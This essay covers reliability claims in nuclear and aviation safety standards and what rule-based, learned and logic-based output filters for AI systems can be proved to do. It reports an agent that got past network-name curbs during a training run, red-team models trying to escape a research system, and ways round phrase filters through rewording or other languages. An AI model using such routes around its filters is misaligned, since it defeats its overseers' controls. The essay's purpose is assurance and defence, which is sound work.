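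DO-254, the companion standard for aircraft electronics, does exempt makers of simple hardware items from extensive documentation of how they designed them. An item is *simple* only if tests and analysis together can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, without any anomalous behaviour. Every other item is *complex*, and a device made entirely of simple parts may still be complex.

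This definition depends on whether people can examine the device completely, not on its size, and the examination can include analysis as well as testing. The trip rule with a noise filter might qualify if engineers built it into a chip, checked every state of a model and tested the chip against that model. The same logic running as software on a processor would fall under DO-178C and could not qualify as a simple hardware item. ONR treats a programmable chip as software, so it does not make this distinction.

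### Where the rules differ

The table shows what each set of rules would offer a small, completely examined device.

| Rules | Credit for simplicity | Number for design faults in software | Limit on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A note that less complex systems might do better | A target band for each level | 1 in 100,000 demands, or 1 in a billion hours |
| ONR | Mainly for a second channel of simple hardware | Yes, supported by the two-part case | 1 in 10,000 for one computer-based system |
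| Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software | Recommends considering a simple second channel | Only where a plant sets reliability targets | Extreme caution below 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC | Complete testing can end the analysis of common-cause failure | No best estimate | None, since it gives no figure |
| DO-178C | None in the objectives | No | None, since it gives no figure |
| DO-254 | Less documentation for items that people can examine completely | Does not cover software | None |

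None of these authorities has a rule that would let an engineer claim a failure probability of 1 in a million, let alone zero, by testing and proving everything about the trip program. That work may let the engineer skip some analysis in America and some documentation in aviation, but the rules that allow this do not convert the work into a probability. The rules that use probabilities do not lower the limit for a program that someone has examined completely.

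### For and against claim limits

The best argument for a limit on failure claims is that the specification may be wrong. Rushby puts the chance of an error in the formal specification at 1 in 10,000, the same as ONR's limit, and testing the code or proving it correct against that specification would not reduce this chance. Both figures are judgments, not measurements, so the agreement is only rough.

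A limit also protects plants from their own engineers' optimism. If an owner could claim a failure probability of 1 in 10 million for one program, the second channel would look like an unnecessary expense. Without that channel, the plant would depend entirely on one team's understanding of what the reactor needs. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the owner has to provide another form of protection whenever the hazard requires a lower probability, even if everyone is convinced the first program is flawless.

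Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether the evidence for a complex system supported a claim of 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and the owner would have an interest in the stronger claim. ONR likewise tells inspectors to reject any claim that self-tests detect 100% of hardware faults in a complex system.

The main objection is that the same limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to very different programs, from the 100,000 lines of Sizewell B's primary system to a three-sensor trip rule. Once a small program has reached that limit, its engineers gain nothing in the safety case by simplifying the program further or proving more about it. ONR allows for a better case in future but does not say what evidence would be sufficient.

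Statistical testing could already support claims beyond the limit for a fast device. At a tenth of a second per test, the 460,000 clean tests needed for a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take about 13 hours. Anyone defending the limit therefore has to doubt that the tests represent real demands or that the expected answers are right. Such doubts may be justified for a large protection system but much weaker for a program with three inputs and no memory.

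The regulators may all be right, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it reflects a shared judgment rather than independent measurements. For its limit, ONR cites Littlewood's 1998 study group, two international nuclear documents and an earlier edition of the common position, which ONR helped to write. The common position refers to nuclear standards that call for caution below the same figure.

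The limit can also be strict for one computer but generous for a pair of systems. Simple hardware avoids many programming mistakes, but its designers can misread the requirements as easily as programmers can. Sizewell B's target of 1 in 10 million left very little room for a mistake shared by both systems. Littlewood and Rushby reserve 1 in 100,000 for shared faults, which is a hundred times that target. If regulators are cautious about single programs because the requirements may be wrong, they should for the same reason be cautious about multiplying the figures for two channels that serve the same safety case.

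Finally, a limit on the pfd does little to restrict claims about long use. An assessor who puts the probability of imperfection at 1 in 10,000 can stay within ONR's limit and still claim at least a 99.99% chance that the program will never fail. None of these authorities has a category for such a claim, so an engineer making one would have to persuade the regulator case by case.

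## What a rule-based output filter can be proved to do

An engineer must specify what an output filter has to block before claiming that it will never fail. For some rules, a proof can cover every text an AI system could produce, but there are others that no program can apply without mistakes.

### Which rules a program can apply exactly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what a rule-based output filter can and cannot be proved to do. The paper is a preprint (version 0.1), and they used AI tools to prepare it, so its claims need checking. The main proof is short, which makes that easier.

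Here, a language model is treated as a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and returns a text. A *policy* is a set of forbidden texts. A *guard* is a program that takes the prompt and the text and either blocks the text or passes it. The guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A guard can meet the first condition alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by passing everything.

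A policy is *decidable* if some program can always work out, in finite time, whether the policy forbids a given text. According to the theorem, for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

A program that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, we can use an exact guard to decide whether any given text is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as the text, so we run the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices, one after another, until it produces the text. This search must end, because the model can produce every text. We then give the guard that prompt and the text, and its verdict is the answer. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact guard.

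For an undecidable policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a guard misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could add those texts as exceptions and obtain an exact guard, which cannot exist for such a policy. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

The argument holds. Amer and colleagues present the theorem as a consequence of classic results by Turing, Gödel and Rice, and they credit Hamlen and colleagues with a similar 2006 theorem about checking programs before they run. Readers are more likely to misapply the theorem than to err by trusting its proof.

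A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for each phrase. Bans on all false statements of ordinary arithmetic and on all programs that would ever delete a file are undecidable. A program might delete a file only if some long calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no program can tell, for every calculation, whether it will finish. But a ban on programs that delete a file within their first million steps is decidable, because the filter can run each program in isolation for a million steps and check whether it deletes a file.

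Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead a reader to do something harmful. Their proof assumes a reader who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, and they warn that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

### What the theorem leaves open

Deployed language models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many forbidden texts, and a guard with a complete list of them would be exact. However, a model that chooses from 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list. For an undecidable policy, there is also no single algorithm that can supply a correct guard for every length limit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every filter on a real model must fail, but the length limit gives engineers no way to build a filter that never fails.

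The theorem also sets no minimum error rate. In ordinary use, nearly all of a model's outputs fall within some finite set of texts. A guard that passed only the permitted texts in this set would let nothing forbidden through, and if the set were large enough, it would block permitted texts as rarely as desired. Again, the proof shows only that such a guard exists. Someone would still have to determine which texts in the set are permitted.

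A low average error rate offers little protection when people are looking for the guard's mistakes, because they do not choose their prompts at random. Any probability of failure on demand (pfd) measured in ordinary use has the same problem. A filter that blocks every forbidden text has no mistakes to find, so its guarantee holds against a determined opponent as long as the opponent can't change the filter or bypass it. This is a reason to aim for perfection in a filter that does not apply to a reactor's shutdown program, whose inputs are not expected to come from someone searching for faults.

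Exact control is also possible over actions. A monitor that stands between programs and the disk can refuse each deletion when a program attempts it, even though no program can determine from the code of every other program whether it will ever delete a file. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if somebody has specified the harmful actions as a definite set and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a related control that uses the Lean proof assistant to check an AI agent's proposed tool calls, such as a request to run a command.

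When the harm lies in what a message says, a monitor must again judge content, because sending a message is an ordinary action. The monitor may also fail to cover every route. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on network names during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### Checking a pattern rule completely

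If a policy is decidable, an exact guard for it exists, but engineers may not be able to recognise it. Amer and colleagues prove that, if infinitely many texts are forbidden, no algorithm can determine for every guard whether it ever lets a forbidden text through. Engineers who want a complete check must therefore use only simple kinds of guard.

The usual choice for text is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time and moves to a new state after each. Many lists of banned phrases and patterns, such as "three digits followed by a letter", can be turned into automata. The specification can also be written as an automaton, and a tool can then compare the two.

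Suppose an output must never contain the text 112. The specification's state only has to record how much of 112 the latest characters match. The table shows the next state for each possible next character.

| Matched so far | Next character is 1 | Next character is 2 | Any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | 11 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11 | 11 | Block | Nothing |
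| Block | Block | Block | Block |

Suppose a programmer writes a filter that starts again from "nothing" whenever a character does not fit. This filter differs from the table in only one cell. After 11, another 1 sends it back to "nothing", although the last two characters are still 11.

The tool runs both automata side by side and records every pair of states that they can reach together. Both start in the state "nothing", and after two 1s both are in the state "11". If the next character is another 1, the specification stays in "11" while the filter returns to "nothing". If a 2 follows, the specification blocks the text but the filter does not. The tool reports 1112 as the shortest text that the filter wrongly passes.

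Once the programmer has corrected that cell, the two automata are always in the same state, so only four pairs of states can occur. Each pair has three kinds of next character, so there are twelve steps to check, and none leads to a disagreement. As with the model of the trip rule, the result covers texts of any length. A brute-force test that treats all other characters as one kind and checks a million texts a second would take 58 minutes to cover all texts of 20 characters and about 385,000 years to cover all texts of 40.

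The comparison finds texts the filter blocks needlessly as well as texts it misses. It also reduces doubt about the formal statement, because anyone can compare a table of twelve cells with the sentence "never emit 112". Rushby ranked this doubt among the largest for verified programs.

The method has practical limits because some short patterns need enormous automata. To block any 1 followed by a 2 exactly ten characters later, an automaton has to track which of the last ten characters were 1s, so it needs about 1,000 states. With a gap of thirty characters, it needs about a billion.

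Some rules cannot be expressed as a finite automaton. Checking that brackets match at any depth of nesting, for example, requires counting without a limit. A program can still apply that rule exactly, but no algorithm can compare every pair of rules of this more general kind. Many programming tools also allow patterns that require a passage to repeat an earlier one, and these can go beyond finite automata. A team that wants complete verification would have to ban such features from its rules.

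The proof covers only the automaton, so engineers must separately verify the program around it. That program has to convert each output into the characters the automaton expects, pass on all of them in order, and hold the output back until the automaton has read it all. Researchers found most of the faults in verified distributed systems in unproved surroundings of this kind.

### Texts and meanings

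Suppose a guest is hiding in room 112 of a hotel, and the hotel's chatbot must not reveal the room number. The corrected filter will never let the text "112" through, though it will also block a harmless price of 2112 dollars. The proof establishes the property "never emit this text", but the guest needs "never reveal this content", and the chatbot could still reveal the room's location in many other ways.

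The difference is easy to overlook because engineers can state the first property exactly and prove it. A misunderstood requirement in a reactor may concern one unusual condition, such as a sensor without power. The gap between a language filter's rule and its purpose can be much wider, because people can express the same content in so many ways. For this reason, Amer and colleagues take the policy as given and leave open whether it captures what people want to prevent. They also cite Glukhov and colleagues, who showed that a filter can fail even on outputs of limited length if the policy depends on what the recipient can work out from them.

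Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, including private or copyrighted material. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter meant to stop a model from copying such passages word for word.

Before the model adds a token, the MemFree filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs in a stored set. If so, the filter rules out the token and the model chooses another. Unlike a filter that blocks a whole answer, MemFree lets the model continue after a match.

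The stored set is a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of which sequences have been entered. It is a long row of switches, all off at first. To enter a sequence, the program calculates seven positions from it and turns on the switches there. To look a sequence up, it calculates the same seven positions and reports a match if all seven switches are on. The program never turns a switch off, so it always recognises a sequence that has been entered. It may also report a match for a new sequence if other entries have turned on all seven of its switches. Ippolito and colleagues accepted such false matches for about 1% of sequences.

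They built the filter from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. To save space, they entered only sequences that occurred at least ten times, on the grounds that models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for one containing all sequences. One processor core could make 10,000 checks in about a twentieth of a second.

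Without the filter, GPT-Neo, a six-billion-parameter model, reproduced passages from more than 12,000 documents word for word. With the filter on, it reproduced four. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they had been left out of the stored set. The filter missed nothing in that set, as its design guarantees, but the paper's claim to prevent "all" exact copying is true only for the larger, 40.5-gigabyte version.

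Near-copies were a bigger problem. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted a passage as copied if it scored above 0.75. By this measure, models without a filter copied up to twice as many passages as exact matching had found. With MemFree on, the model often changed a word or two where the filter required it and then continued copying the original. In 0.16% of the samples, the filter raised the similarity score by more than 0.1.

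They saw the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial programming assistant with an optional filter for matches of about 150 characters with public code. The filter sometimes let through near-copies of common code, even when nobody was trying to get round it. That result is from 2022 and does not show how well the filter works now. Ippolito and colleagues also tested MemFree on Pythia, a newer family of models trained on the same collection as GPT-Neo. MemFree still reduced near-copying, but slightly less well than on GPT-Neo, and Pythia produced more near-copies to begin with.

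A broader rule would catch more near-copies and block more legitimate text. Even the exact rule would stop at least one ten-token sequence in more than 86% of the reference summaries for a set of scientific papers, and in a similar share for a set of American bills. In a set of Russian texts, it would have stopped 43% of all sequences, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and breaks Russian words into many small pieces. Ippolito and colleagues caution that even their BLEU threshold, which could replace exact matching, may count some passages that a reader would not regard as copied and miss others that a reader would.

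### Filters that learn

Many commercial guardrails try to judge meaning directly, using models trained on examples. Nobody has a short specification to check such a model against, so designers can't check the rule completely and have to rely on measured error rates.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested several such products, including Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's Moderation API. They also used language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The tests used both harmful requests and legitimate requests, some of which resembled harmful ones. Stricter protection often interfered more with legitimate use. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail was among those tested, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

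Their main score, F1, combines missed harmful outputs with needless blocking, so an assessor can't tell from it alone how often a forbidden output gets through. They report an earlier finding that language models used as moderators caught as few as 43.1% of violations in one evaluation. A filter with that detection rate would miss more than half of all demands, which is far from a near-zero failure claim, although the figure comes from older systems and one dataset.

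Kumar and colleagues grouped the guardrails into commercial services, small trained classifiers and large language models acting as judges. They had no separate group for purely rule-based filters, so their results cannot show how such filters perform. Their general hypothesis, that any attempt to block more harmful content must make a system less useful, also does not apply to every rule. Correcting the one wrong cell in the 112 filter made it block texts such as 1112 without blocking any permitted text. The trade-off appears when the policy's boundary is unclear or too complicated for the filter to follow, as it usually is for harmful language.

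| Type of filter | What engineers can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text or pattern | That it blocks every text in a defined set and no others | Whether the set captures the intended meaning |
| Learned classifier or judge | How often it erred on a set of examples | How often it will err on other texts, especially when people look for its mistakes |
| Logical rules with a learned translator | That a translated statement follows from the rules | Whether the rules and the translation are right |

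### Logical rules with a translator in front

The last kind of filter in the table is meant to combine proof with an understanding of language. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) said that its tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". When the product went on general sale, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure.

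The research behind the product first appeared in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). Another version under the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the system works. Language models first translate a company's written policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a customer, several language models each translate the answer into a logical statement. If their translations agree, a program called a solver works out whether the statement follows from the rules.

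The solver is good at reasoning that language models do poorly. An and colleagues describe a park with an admission fee, a discount for people over 65, a processing charge, a tax and discounted credits. A chatbot tells a senior visitor that $35.40 is not enough to enter in the low season. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted that answer. The solver found that the visitor could get in for just under $35.34 by buying $15 of credits for $9, compared with $35.75 without credits.

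But the solver works only from the translators' output. An and colleagues tested the system on 1,689 answers, of which 1,131 followed from the policy and 558 did not. The table compares their system with language models that judged the same answers directly.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | "Soundness" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, with three translations that must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 42.4% |
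| Logic, with one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One language-model judge, with extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% | 67.0% |

The 99.4% figure depends on an unusual definition. An and colleagues divide the wrong approvals by all decisions, including those about correct answers, and subtract the result from one:

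1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A system that approved nothing would score 100%. One that approved a random 1% of the answers would score about 99.7%, more than the real system. The definition may suit a company that wants few customers to receive a wrong answer marked as valid, but it does not measure how well the system detects wrong answers.

The relevant figure for a safety filter is the share of wrong answers it approved, which was 10 of 558, or about 1 in 56. With so few errors, the true rate on similar answers could be as high as 3%. Bayless and colleagues call their false-positive rate "near-zero". A probability of failure on demand of 1 in 56 would fall in the weakest band of the IEC 61508 standard.

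Caution also explains much of the improvement over the language-model judges. The logic-based system approved far fewer answers of every kind and rejected 85% of the correct ones. Of the 179 answers it approved, about 1 in 18 was wrong, compared with about 1 in 14 for the judge with extended reasoning.

AWS's announcements do not match these results if "accuracy" has its usual meaning, the share of all decisions that are right. Accuracy on this test was 42.4% in the strictest setting. AWS wrote "up to", so its figure may come from a better result on other data, or it may measure something closer to the paper's soundness. A buyer should ask which answers AWS counted and how many wrong ones the filter approved.

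The errors may also be linked. With one translation, the system approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. If three translators erred independently at that rate, all three would err on the same answer about once in every 9,000 wrong answers. The actual rate was about 160 times higher. The translators may have misread the same sentences, as programmers do. All three also relied on the same formal version of the policy, so a mistake there would affect every translation. Some of the benchmark's labels might be wrong too.

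The documentation makes weaker claims than the announcements. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the accuracy of a check depends on how well language models translate the text into logic. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. For example, if the policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, the system might accept a student's claim that a fake note allows them to submit homework late. The product only reports its findings, so the customer's own program has to block an answer that fails the check.

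*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system meant to make the translation more reliable. Several language models translate a sentence into a logic for sequences of events. The system turns each candidate into an automaton, compares the automata, and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single formula. It correctly translated 96.4% of the sentences in one strict test set and 100% in another, but the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Company policies and laws contain such sentences too, and they can't be discarded there because people have to follow them. For driving laws, the main obstacle was a lack of suitable logical terms for what the laws described.

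In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a different check, which they tried on two Texas legal codes. A language model translates a legal sentence into logic, turns the result back into English, and translates that English into logic again. If a formal tool finds the two logical versions equivalent, the researchers count this as evidence that the translation is faithful. It can't be a proof, because the first translation may drop a condition, which would then be missing from both versions.

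Engineers can avoid the translator if they control the format of the output. They could require the chatbot to fill in a form with the visitor's age, the season and the price, instead of writing a paragraph about park admission. A small program could then compare each entry with the rules, and a tool could verify that program for every combination of entries. The proof would cover the price charged for each age on the form, but not whether a visitor who gave an age of 66 was telling the truth.

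## A worked assessment of two output filters

Engineers can check a filter most easily when they also control the output format. Suppose an AI model runs the pumps and valves of a waterworks and can act only by sending 24-bit commands, and a filter passes only the commands on an approved list. A second filter blocks listed phrasings to stop a public chatbot, which answers in ordinary sentences, from explaining how to make a poisonous gas. Both filters are imaginary, and their failure figures are illustrative.

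Each filter backs up the model's training, which should prevent dangerous outputs. In the two-channel argument, the training is channel A, which will sometimes fail, and the filter is channel B, which may be perfect. A demand on the pair is an occasion, such as a request for the gas recipe, when the model might produce a forbidden output. The training fails if the model produces that output, and the filter fails if it then lets the output through.

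### The command filter

The first 8 bits of a command identify a device and the other 16 give its setting, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible commands. Suppose the engineers approve 1,000 of them. The filter can then be a 2-megabyte table with a yes or no for every possible command. At a million commands a second, a test rig can test every command in about 17 seconds and check that the filter passes the 1,000 and blocks everything else. The filter stores nothing between commands, so their order doesn't affect its output.

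If the run finds no errors, the code is unlikely to contain a mistake. But the run cannot establish the critical property, that the model never puts the waterworks into a dangerous state, and several doubts about it remain.

| Doubt | Illustrative probability | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The approved list is wrong or incomplete | 0.005 | A second hazard analysis by another team; simulation of commands in combination |
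| The filter and the receiver read a command differently | 0.002 | A full run with the real receiver attached |
| Commands can reach the machinery by another route | 0.002 | A single physical connection; a security team's search for other routes |
| The installed filter differs from the tested one | 0.001 | A repeat of the full run on the installed device |
| The program that judged the test was faulty | 0.0001 | A second judge; deliberate errors planted in the table |
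| Sum | 0.0101 | |

The probability of imperfection is therefore at most about 1 in 100, if the list of doubts is complete. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a possibly perfect channel, so this bound is at the cautious end. They also admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

Half of the total comes from the approved list. Closing a valve and starting the pump behind it may each be safe, but doing both could burst a pipe, and a list of single commands cannot express that. Engineers could run a simulation of the waterworks through every ordered pair of approved commands. At a thousand a second, the million pairs would take 17 minutes, and sequences of three would take almost 12 days. If some pairs turn out to be dangerous, the filter will need to remember earlier commands. Testing it on every pair of possible commands would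 then take about nine years, even at a million pairs a second, so the engineers would do better to use a model checker.

The second doubt is whether the receiver interprets commands the same way the filter does. Suppose the model sends an approved command to run a pump at speed 1,200. The setting takes two bytes, and some computers store the more significant byte first while others store it last. A receiver that expects the opposite order from the filter will read 1,200 as 45,060. A test of the filter alone would miss this, so the engineers should connect the real receiver, with the machinery switched off, and record how it interprets each command.

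The last two doubts are easier to reduce. The engineers can repeat the 17-second run on the installed device every time it restarts. They can also change a hundred entries in a copy of the table and check whether the judging program reports all of them.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a way to tell which doubts a test really addresses. Evidence for a claim is strong only if it would be unlikely to appear when the claim is false. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

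weight = [P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)] ÷ [P(evidence if the claim is true) + P(evidence if it is false)].

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence and zero for evidence that makes no difference. A clean exhaustive run has a weight of nearly 1 for the claim that the table matches the approved list, because a table with a wrong entry could pass only if the judge was also faulty. The same run has a weight of zero for the claim that the list is safe, because it would be just as clean if the list contained a dangerous command.

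A search for other routes to the machinery falls in between. Suppose an assessor starts with a 2% doubt that such a route exists, and a security team would find one 90% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the weight is (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 0.82, and the assessor's doubt falls to

0.02 × 0.1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.002,

which is the figure in the list. AI companies already carry out searches of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet and escape the boundaries of its research system. The hard part is to justify the 90%. Engineers could plant 20 routes and count how many the team finds, but planted routes may be easier to find than accidental ones.

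Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that a list of threats is complete. The sum of 0.0101 includes no allowance for doubts that nobody thought of. It also leaves out the harm the filter might do by blocking a command. If the engineers forgot to approve the command that opens a relief valve, the filter would stop the model from preventing a burst pipe. An assessor should treat this as a separate kind of imperfection, like a false alarm in a reactor protection system, and give it its own figure.

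Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on such judgments in most cases, but they find it useful to try a range of values. Here, removing all doubt about the test judge would lower the total only from 0.0101 to 0.01, whereas a tenfold increase in the doubt about the approved list would raise it to 0.055. The engineers should therefore spend their next month on the hazard analysis, and that conclusion would hold even if the other figures were far off.

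### The phrase filter

An engineer could convert the second filter's list into a finite automaton and prove that no listed phrase gets through. For that narrow property, the probability of imperfection might also be about 0.01. But what matters is that the chatbot never explains how to make the gas, and the filter is perfect in that respect only if every possible explanation contains a listed phrase.

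Suppose the recipe has ten steps and there are ten ways to word each step, which gives ten billion versions. The filter's list contains nine of the ten wordings for every step, so a version gets through only if all ten steps use the unlisted wording. If the wordings are chosen at random, the filter's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is one in ten billion, which is excellent. The filter is still imperfect, because one version gets through, and somebody who knows the list can ask for that version every time.

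Real language offers far more ways around the list, such as writing in another language or using a code for the chemicals' names. An assessor can usually prove the filter imperfect in a few minutes by writing one explanation that it passes, which makes the probability of imperfection exactly 1. Even before anyone tries, that probability should be close to 1, and adding another thousand phrases to the list would hardly change it.

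The phrase filter may still be worth having, but its designers have to treat it as a channel that sometimes fails. They could collect dangerous answers that the trained chatbot has actually given and count how many the filter blocks. If the training fails on one demand in 1,000 and the filter misses a tenth of the resulting answers, the pair fails on

0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 demands.

This multiplication doesn't assume that the channels fail independently, because the second figure comes only from cases where the first channel failed. A miss rate measured on dangerous texts from the internet would not be suitable, because the chatbot may word its answers differently. Collecting 1,000 dangerous answers at that failure rate would take about a million demands, and the result would hold only while users kept making the same kinds of request.

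### Adding the model's training

For the command filter, the two-channel bound uses the probability of imperfection. If the training has a pfd of 0.001 in ordinary use, then before any allowance for shared faults,

P(the pair fails) ≤ 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

With the phrase filter, the same calculation gives 0.001 × 1, or 1 in 1,000, which is no better than the training alone.

Littlewood and Rushby would add the common-cause doubt C, for which they used 1 in 100,000. That seems too small for the waterworks, because the people who wrote the approved list probably also decided which commands the training should discourage, and they may have used the same hazard analysis for both. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis missed a danger, Littlewood and Rushby's cautious method makes C alone 1 in 1,000, and the filter then adds nothing to the guarantee.

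The training's figure also goes out of date sooner than the filter's. A company that replaces the model has to measure the training's pfd again, because the new model may fail more often or on different demands. The filter's 0.01 remains valid as long as the filter, the receiver and the waterworks stay the same. If the new model is more capable, though, the security team would have to repeat its search, because the model might find a route around the filter that its predecessor could not use.

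### An opponent who chooses the demands

The bound of 1 in 100,000 applies when demands arrive independently of the filter's faults. Littlewood and Rushby did not analyse opponents who look for those faults. The derivation below extends their proof for this example, but it is not their result, and nobody has reviewed it.

However the demands arise, the first part of their proof gives

P(the pair fails) ≤ P(training fails | filter is imperfect) × P(filter is imperfect).

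The next step replaces the first factor with the training's ordinary pfd of 0.001, on the grounds that a fault in the filter tells us nothing about whether the training will fail on this demand. An opponent who knows the filter's faults makes that false. If the filter has a hole, the opponent sends the model a prompt that makes it produce exactly the output that fits through the hole. The training then fails because the filter is imperfect, and the first factor can be as high as 1. What remains is

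P(the pair fails) ≤ 1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100.

It would not help to measure the training's failure rate again under attack and put the new figure into the old formula. Suppose opponents attack only when they know of a hole, and always succeed in making the training fail. The training's overall failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011.

Multiplying this by 0.01 gives about 1 in 9,000. But the probability that the training fails and the filter is also imperfect is 1 in 100, so the product is about 90 times too low.

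Some opponents can make the model misbehave at will but know nothing about the filter. The disputed step still holds against them, because their choice of demands does not depend on the filter's faults. But the training's pfd is now 1, so the bound is again 0.01. These opponents may need many attempts to find a hole in the filter. If the model sends one command a second, trying all 16.8 million commands would take 194 days, which is long enough for an operator to notice the blocked commands and disconnect the model.

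| | Command filter | Phrase filter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of imperfection for the property that matters | 0.01 | Close to 1 |
| Bound in ordinary use, before common-cause doubt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bound against an opponent who can make the training fail at will | 1 in 100 | Close to 1, so no useful guarantee |

The 1 in 100 is the chance that the filter has a hole, not the share of attacks that succeed. An opponent could use such a hole every day until somebody closes it. There is a 99% chance that the filter is perfect and no attack ever succeeds.

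For the same reason, the limit of 0.01 covers a whole campaign of attacks as well as a single one. The limit holds only if the assessor considered attackers when estimating the doubts. An estimate of 0.002 for the chance of another route to the machinery might be fair if only accidents could open one, but far too low if someone might bribe a technician to connect a second cable.

### A billion demands

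Suppose a buyer can choose between two filters, each of which will receive a billion forbidden outputs. At a million a day, a billion would arrive in less than three years. The first filter has a known pfd of 1 in a million, which is a hundred times lower than the lowest pfd the British nuclear regulator would accept for a single computer-based system. The second has a 99% probability of being perfect, but nobody knows how often it would fail if it is not.

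| | Pfd of 1 in a million | 99% probability of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure in a billion demands | Practically zero | At least 99% |
| Average number of failures | 1,000 | Anything up to 10 million |
| What the buyer will probably see | Between 900 and 1,100 failures | None |

The range in the first column assumes that the demands are independent. In the second column, the average is 1% of the number of failures the filter would have if it were imperfect. If an imperfect filter failed on one demand in a million, the average would be only 10 failures. The two filters have the same average if an imperfect filter would fail on one demand in 10,000. Above that rate, the possibly perfect filter has more failures on average, although it will probably have none.

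If each failure does small, repairable harm, such as letting one rude message through, the buyer should care mainly about the average and may prefer the first filter. If a single failure could kill many people, the first filter is useless, because about a thousand failures are practically certain. The second filter would still carry a 1% risk, but over so many demands it is safer than any filter with a pfd of 1 in a million.

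The buyer can reduce the risk of using the second filter by withdrawing it after its first failure, but only if people can recognise the failure and survive it.

### Numbers in published safety cases

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can propagate failure probabilities to its conclusion, as nuclear safety cases do.

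In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single guardrail can be enough for an AI agent, because the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. They propose three layers, using the example of a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies before it sets off. The second checks whether the surroundings are within the conditions the designers certified, and the third controls the robot's movements.

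They give the layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, based on published results for other systems. For the first layer, they cite one tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in a benchmark and another that prevented every hazardous action in tests with physical agents. For the second, they start from a finding that language models failed to detect 12.24% of requests outside their domain, but assume a purpose-built checker instead. For the third, they cite experiments in which a control method substantially reduced safety violations by robots.

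The simplest calculation adds the doubts, as an assessor would for the command filter:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77.

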